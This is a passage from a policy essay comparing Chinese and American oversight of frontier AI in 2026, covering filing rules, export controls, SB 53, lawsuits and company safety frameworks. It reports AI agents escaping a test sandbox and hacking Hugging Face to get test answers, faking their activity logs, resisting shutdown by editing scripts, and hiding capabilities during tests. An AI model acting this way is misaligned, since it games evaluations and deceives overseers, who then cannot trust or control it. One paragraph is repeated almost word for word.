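Governments also influence companies with money. Lawfare describes Chinese cities competing to reward AI developers in 2026, with Beijing offering vouchers for computing power and other local governments offering subsidies. A city could make this support conditional on safety testing, but the schemes mainly encourage companies to build more and faster, which works against the caution that the CAC's rules are meant to produce.

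Since June 2026, Chinese officials have held closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce leads the talks, which have involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options range from only requiring companies to register basic tools to permanently barring foreign access to China's strongest future models. A company that takes part in such talks might delay or change a release without any published rule, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from a voluntary decision.

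### Open weights and models that stay inside the company

The filing duty depends on offering a service to the public. GB/T 45654-2025 defines a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public", and a provider as someone who offers it through an interactive interface, such as a chat window, or through a programming interface for other software. On this wording, a company would not have to file a model it uses only for its own research or coding, however capable the model is and however long the company uses it.

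This gap matters because some dangers arise before launch. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) describes models that broke out of a test environment and intruded into real outside systems to raise their test scores. A rule that applies only when a company opens its product to the public would come too late for such an incident.

The rules are less clear for open-weight releases. Posting a model's parameters for others to download also appears to fall outside the definition, because the upload alone doesn't provide a chat window or a programming interface. But the developer must file the model if it runs a public chatbot on it, and so must any other company that downloads the model and uses it to build a public service in China. Since big Chinese developers usually run chatbots, many of their open models have probably been through the tests. The 90% test applies to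 the model without its filters, which is close to what a downloader gets.

But passing the test offers little protection once the weights are public. TC260 acknowledges that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't repair every copy. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre, with stricter treatment for more capable models, according to AI Safety in China. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they expect this could change quickly if capabilities jump.

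The government has reasons to hesitate before restricting open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention, investment and talent. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve large numbers of users while training their next models. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing may introduce rules that vary with the level of risk.

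Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and made its weights available two weeks later. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations among those it evaluated, about four months behind the American frontier. Z.ai said that these abilities had advanced faster than it expected during the later stages of training, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The 90% test would not have caught these abilities, because it measures how often a model's answers contain listed kinds of bad content and sets no limit on how good a model may be at breaking into computers.

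### Frontier risks

As of June 2026, no binding national rule or national standard in China explicitly covered frontier risks, though several documents came close. The table shows the legal force of each of the main ones. In a paper presented that month, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the existing measures mainly targeted content and security harms, and recommended that regulators require companies to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks.

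| Document | Date | Legal force | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | In effect August 2023 | Binding | Not explicitly covered |
| Labelling rules and their standard | In effect September 2025 | Binding | Not covered |
| Emergency response guide | September 2025 | Guidance | AI-generated cyber attacks are among the incidents listed |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Binding, but with no new duties for AI developers | General support for monitoring and assessing AI risks |
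| GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect November 2025 | Recommended, but used in filing | Not explicitly covered |
| Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Loss of control, deception of testers, autonomous cyber attacks |
| Export-control proposal | October 2026 | Draft, with some registration required in the meantime | Tools for writing malicious code and finding software flaws |

The Cybersecurity Law is binding, but *AI Safety in China #23* describes its new article on AI as mainly a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers. The newsletter also notes that the emergency guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, despite its entry on cyber attacks. Other official documents cover AI risks unevenly. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a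 government white paper on arms control mentions the risk of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but omits AI's other possible contributions to weapons and cyber attacks.

State-backed testing has gone further than the law. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, according to AI Safety in China. The academy has tended to publish results without naming the companies, which probably puts less pressure on each one than British Columbia's scorecard put on each pulp mill.

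The yearly frameworks show how quickly official thinking has changed. In 2025 TC260 added the prevention of loss of control to its principles, and Framework 3.0 covers the subject in much more detail. It describes models that refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script, and others that noticed they were being tested and hid what they could do. It lists agents that launch unrequested cyber attacks to complete a legitimate task. It also says that self-improving AI systems could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

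TC260's framework calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks and for prompt action on dangers to human survival. It also makes innovation the first priority and asks regulators to be tolerant of research and development. It includes safety guidelines for developers and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Companies are not legally required to follow any of it.

That could change in the same way that GB/T 45654-2025 came to matter. TC260 published the first framework in September 2024 and, four months later, a plan for the standards that would put it into practice. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, asked it at its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. If the group writes a standard on dangerous capabilities and the CAC uses it in filing, companies will have to take it seriously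 even if it is only recommended. TC260's priorities for 2026, published in April, were mostly nearer problems, such as the safety of agents, human-like chatbots and personal data, according to AI Safety in China. A general AI law could go further. Two groups of scholars are drafting proposals for one, and both proposals now include extreme risks, but it is uncertain whether the government will ever pass such a law.

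The proposed export controls, by contrast, depend on what a technology can do. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries opened a consultation on adding 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. They proposed prohibiting exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restricting exports of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The public had until 15 November to comment. The notice already requires companies to register specified exports in advance until the new catalogue takes effect, according to EconoTimes.

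The exemptions are wide. The controls would not cover technology that a developer has already released as open source, or remote use of a model through a website or programming interface. They would apply if a company sent a restricted model abroad for a customer to run locally. A Chinese developer might therefore need permission to install a cyber tool for one foreign client but not to keep offering a similar tool that anyone can already download.

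The proposal is also about who gets the technology abroad. As EconoTimes describes it, the proposal would neither require a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities nor stop it from offering the same tool to customers in China. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it has updated the catalogue several times since 2001. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is signalling that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so.

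## How American rules reach into a company

The United States has no filing procedure like China's. American public authority reaches an AI company mainly through state disclosure laws, lawsuits, federal pressure and the legal rights of the company's employees.

### State disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The definition doesn't mention where a developer is based, so the law could probably also cover a Chinese company that offers a big enough model in California.

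A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a major change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

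SB 53 lets companies choose their own tests and danger thresholds. Unlike China's GB/T 45654-2025, it sets no pass mark. A company could therefore follow a weak framework, release a dangerous model and still comply with this part of the law.

SB 53 addresses the frontier risks that China's binding rules leave out. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

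The law also covers models used only inside a company and the release of open weights, both of which the Chinese filing duty appears to miss. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, so uploading the weights alone triggers the duty to publish.

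Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Companies can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review the incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't specify what it should do with the summaries or give it the power to stop a release.

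Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. A company just large enough for the strictest duties takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a single fine would be less than a day's revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

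New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will also have to publish safety frameworks, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. New York has already opened registration for these companies. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, and until then companies can largely choose which outsiders see their work and how much they see.

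### SB 53 in its first year

The law faced a serious test within seven months. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside world. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

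OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53, according to the state. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring or controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply if this happens during a test designed to produce that behaviour.

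KQED reads the exception for tests as covering OpenAI's evaluation. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the fourth category applied, though the state would also have to show the higher catastrophic risk. The emergency office has read the law narrowly, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

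The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed their own incidents. KQED pointed out in July that silence from other developers, including the Chinese ones, did not mean that their models had behaved well. Counts of known incidents therefore partly reflect how candid each company is, and comparing the two countries by these counts would make more open companies look worse.

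Another dispute concerns a company's duty to follow its own framework. In February the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). By September the group was alleging at least three violations that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in May OpenAI published the framework required by SB 53. It promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them.

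OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements. If the Midas Project is right, this looks like the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, with one framework for the regulator and another for daily work. But OpenAI did real testing, and it gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover loss of control either, so the missing assessment of that risk matters more than the missing tier numbers.

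The dispute also exposes a weakness in laws that enforce a company's own promises. Outsiders could accuse OpenAI because its framework was specific about tiers and categories, and they would have had much less to check if it had been vaguer.

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the emergency office's first summary of incident reports as due on 1 January 2027. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated,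 so readers won't be able to use it to compare companies.

California is already trying to tighten its rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that included a kill switch, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight".

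OpenAI opposed SB 53 before its own models escaped, but now it too wants a stronger law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may reflect real concern, or a wish to help shape rules that were coming anyway. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. It is much harder to know whether its audits would have found the flaw in time.

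### Lawsuits

A court can hear a case about AI without any law written for AI. The families of people who died after using a chatbot can sue its maker for wrongful death, and the company pays damages if it loses. A plaintiff can usually demand internal documents during the case.

A lawsuit can change a product long before a verdict. In 2025 a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. By late September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he was "encouraged" by what the company had done since, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI was also facing public criticism and questions from the attorney general, so the lawsuit may not be the only reason it acted.

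State governments also sue under consumer-protection law. In 2026 Kentucky brought the first state case over an AI chatbot, suing the company behind Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that some companies had begun to change their policies in case of an investigation. On 1 June Florida sued OpenAI, and Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office called it the first suit by a state against the company in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The complaint combines claims under a consumer-protection statute with older ones such as negligence, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

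*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The states allege, among other things, that the chatbot hurt children, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. These suits give companies a strong reason to work on how chatbots treat vulnerable people, but less reason to test whether a model could help make a pathogen, because there is no victim yet who could sue.

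California's suit of 16 November 2026 was about frontier risk. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, and misled the public about its precautions. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

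Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could also count each misled customer as a violation, which would make the total far larger. The order to change practices is probably the bigger threat, since it could affect how OpenAI tests every future model.

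The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents and revealed the larger number when it answered the Attorney General's office. Bonta still accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of responding to subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. Fifteen states have joined a separate demand for transparency about the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

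Lawsuits can also discourage the openness that SB 53 is meant to create. California is using OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing as evidence of deception. A cautious lawyer might advise another company to promise less, much as Q Corp avoided writing down the internal pollution limits at its American factory.

Bonta also had a power over OpenAI that he lacks over most of its rivals, including Google and Meta, because OpenAI began as a charity and California's Attorney General oversees charitable assets in the state. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, his office negotiated for concessions, including that the company would prioritise safety and stay in California, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

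### Federal pressure before a release

*What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes the slimmed-down order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order calls for a voluntary framework for the thirty-day testing before release, which companies can legally decline to join. It also creates a clearinghouse where companies and the government can share information about software flaws.

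The order states that it does not require a license or approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement. It would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress. Without either, courts would quickly have blocked a permit scheme.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Violating export controls can be a crime, so Anthropic had little choice but to comply while the directive stood. It withdrew both models entirely, presumably because a public service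 can't easily check the nationality of every user. They returned on 1 July.

OpenAI followed on 26 June, confirming that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It released the model more widely in July.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, whatever the order says. In June the government forced one leading developer to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to restrict a launch. Any company planning a major release now has good reason to get the government's agreement first, even though no published rule requires it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created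 a De Facto Licensing System* also calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but the word "licensing" suggests a more orderly process than what happened. A company applying for a licence can normally read the criteria and appeal a refusal. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS.

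A Chinese company filing a chatbot has the advantage here because it can read the standard in advance. But the American interventions dealt with the security risks of highly capable models, and the Chinese standard does not explicitly cover those risks. An American company could challenge a directive in court, but the one against Anthropic lasted only 19 days, less time than most cases take.

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would let the government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, but none had become law by 4 December. Congress has not overridden the state laws either. Trump's December 2025 order directed his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework that would override them, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Under one of its own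 clauses, SB 53 would give way to any such federal law.

### Employees who report problems

Staff usually know about a skipped test or an escaped model before anyone else does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter.

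SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A panel convened by Governor Newsom had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but late amendments excluded thousands of lower-level staff, freelancers and outside partners. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53, but they are less protected if they report something dangerous that is legal.

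On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, a move that tested how free employees feel to speak. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

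The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside OpenAI.

SB 53 may offer them little help even if their account is right. Safety researchers could well count as covered employees, but the law protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, not reports to an outside evaluator. OpenAI could have punished a conversation about safety without breaking this part of the law. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality policy while trying to tell an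 evaluator something important. Either way, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell outside evaluators, who were among the main sources of public information about the Hugging Face attack.

### How light is the touch?

American regulation is light-touch before a release but unpredictable afterwards. No federal statute makes a company test a frontier model, and California lets each developer write the rules it must follow. Yet in 2026 Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI restricted a launch and faces a suit that could change how it runs its laboratory. This unpredictability may make some companies more careful, but they can't learn from it which precautions would be enough.

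The pressure also varies greatly between companies. Much of the visible action over frontier risks in 2026 fell on OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, according to KQED, they were also the only two frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. Part of the reason is surely that they build some of the most capable models. But OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents and was sued, which a rival will have noticed when deciding whether to disclose its own.

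## What companies promise without being required to

American AI companies began publishing plans for frontier risks in September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 required the largest of them to do so. Chinese companies have signed voluntary pledges too, but these are vaguer about frontier risks. DeepSeek's plan of December 2026 appears to be the first from a large Chinese developer.

### The Seoul and Chinese pledges

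In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic equivalent, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud business, but not Moonshot.

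The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese research institutions, issued a revised version in July 2025. Despite its title, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) is a list of pledges, not a safety framework for any one company. The table compares the main clauses. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

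| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Red-team models before each release or update, with priority on reasoning and on uses such as education, health care, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Define in advance which risks would be intolerable, and check how close each model is | Set "realistic" safety baselines |
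| If the risk is too high | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | Follow the company's own process for reducing risks |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on progress, with exceptions for sensitive information | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and potential risks |
| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Name a leader responsible for safety and set up a specialised team |
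| Open weights | No specific clause | Take "appropriate" safety measures |

Some of the wording is identical in the Seoul and Chinese texts. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw good reason to think the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese text is more thorough on protecting data and infrastructure, and it covers open releases, which matter more to Chinese developers.

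The biggest difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to stop if a model is too dangerous, and the Chinese signatories did not. A Seoul signatory has to decide in advance what risks would be intolerable, and must not build or release a model if it can't reduce those risks enough. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

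The 2025 revision moved slightly closer to the Seoul text by adding promises to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" and to co-operate internationally. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the revision doesn't define the frontier risks it refers to, and that it dropped the original's mentions of agents and robots. At the release event, however, Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warned specifically that people could misuse AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

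### What "voluntary" means in each country

Governments were involved in both sets of promises. The UK and South Korean governments secured the Seoul commitments, but neither is the main regulator of the American companies that signed. An American company that refused would probably have risked little more than some bad publicity.

The Chinese companies made their promises domestically, through the alliance, which the industry ministry guides. Yu's academy, part of the ministry, led the work, and Yu is also the alliance's secretary-general. The academy tests AI models and advises on policy, so companies have reasons to stay on good terms with it, although the CAC handles filing.

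The alliance's earlier work also gives Chinese companies a reason to take its pledges seriously, because a new pledge may lead to binding rules. According to Singer, the alliance's working groups drew up recommendations and a joint industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Companies pressed to sign commitments may still face little pressure to comply. The academy said in 2025 that it would follow up on the commitments through disclosure and testing. Since March of that year it had been collecting examples of what companies were doing, and by July a public website listed 43. Concordia AI found them relatively generic, with little detail on individual companies, so an outsider could not use them to check whether, say, Tencent had red-teamed a particular model.

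Published accounts don't make clear which companies stand behind the revised text. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader commented under the article that this was misleading, because the supposed second round was only a plan for future work and DeepSeek had already disclosed how it was carrying out the first commitments. Concordia AI's account gives the commenter some support. It describes five new signatories, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Moonshot was not among the five newcomers.

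### Who kept the Seoul promise

Sources also give different counts of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul text. In January 2025 Singer counted only Zhipu, while Zhang and colleagues count Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Both counts were correct when written, because the British government updated its list of signatories on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that the number of Chinese companies on the list had increased significantly, with MiniMax among them.

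On 7 February 2025 the British government updated its list of signatories, and MLex (2025) reported that significantly more Chinese companies were on it, including MiniMax.

The signatories had promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris three days after that update. None of the three Chinese companies published one by then or in the following months, according to Zhang and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai (Zhipu) when it finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

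Companies elsewhere broke the promise too. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine of the 11 American signatories, three of the six from other countries and none of the three Chinese ones. IBM and Inflection AI were the two American signatories that had not published one. The gap between the two countries is wide, but three companies are too few to say much about Chinese developers in general, especially as most of the large ones never signed.

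### How a safety framework works

The core of a safety framework is a set of "if-then" commitments, which tie each dangerous ability to particular safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. One of its thresholds concerned models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. If a model reached that threshold, the policy required Anthropic to protect its weights better against theft and make it harder to misuse. In May 2025 the company could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

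No American law required any of this at the time. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. That is the company's own judgement, but the safeguards are real and Anthropic introduced them with a particular model, so this is one of the better examples of a voluntary promise changing what a company did.

Frameworks vary in how much they specify. All 12 frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include something on accountability and policy updates, but three, including xAI's, don't cover how often the company will test its models. A published framework can also be weak. The July 2026 index gave xAI a D for its framework, just above the D- that Alibaba and Z.ai received without publishing one.

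Companies also mostly check for themselves whether they keep their promises. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted several lapses, according to Anthropic (2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders learned of them because it chose to publish them.

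### Which came first, the frameworks or the laws

Anthropic's first frontier safety policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 such policies by March 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. California did not enact SB 53 until September 2025.

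So American law can't have required the first frameworks. It is less clear that companies wrote the later ones unprompted, since many had promised governments in Seoul that they would publish by February 2025. Some may also have expected legislation and wanted to act before it came.

The companies also influenced the law. Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would become a model for legislation, and it says the principles behind such policies helped inform early AI rules. Zhang and colleagues agree that company frameworks informed the laws in California and New York and the European code of practice. An American company whose conduct now matches SB 53 may therefore have already been doing what the law requires. The law still matters for companies that would not otherwise have written a framework, and for any that want to stop following theirs.

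### The Shanghai framework and DeepSeek's policy

China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks came from two organizations that don't sell chatbots, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the research group Concordia AI. They published it in July 2025 as a guide for developers to adopt.

The framework sets yellow lines and red lines. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents, and the framework recommends specific tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills to check for this. It also covers cyber attacks, manipulation, self-replication, models that deceive their developers,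 and AI systems that carry out AI research without human control.

The two organisations tried the method on 18 leading models, using testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and published the results alongside the framework. Elmgren and colleagues called this a significant step forward for Chinese risk evaluation, but judged the field far less developed in China than in the United States and Britain.

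Eleven months after the guide came out, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. It criticised all three for relying on government guidance for the most extreme risks.

DeepSeek changed course on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy on what it calls systemic risk, covering cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the company sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers, L1 to L3, and the policy sets out how it will assess and reduce risks and approve releases. DeepSeek made its name with open models, but TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy also restricts when the company will open a model's weights.

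DeepSeek's reasons are uncertain. It never signed the Seoul text, so it was not belatedly keeping that promise. TC260 had published its Governance Framework 3.0, with much more on loss of control, less than three months earlier, and this may have prompted DeepSeek to act. European law may also have influenced it. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's term, and DeepSeek's four areas closely match the four in the European code of practice. They also overlap heavily with the Shanghai framework, though DeepSeek wrote its own policy rather than simply adopting the Shanghai lines. The policy is too new for anyone to know whether it will delay a release.

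### The retreat from promises to pause

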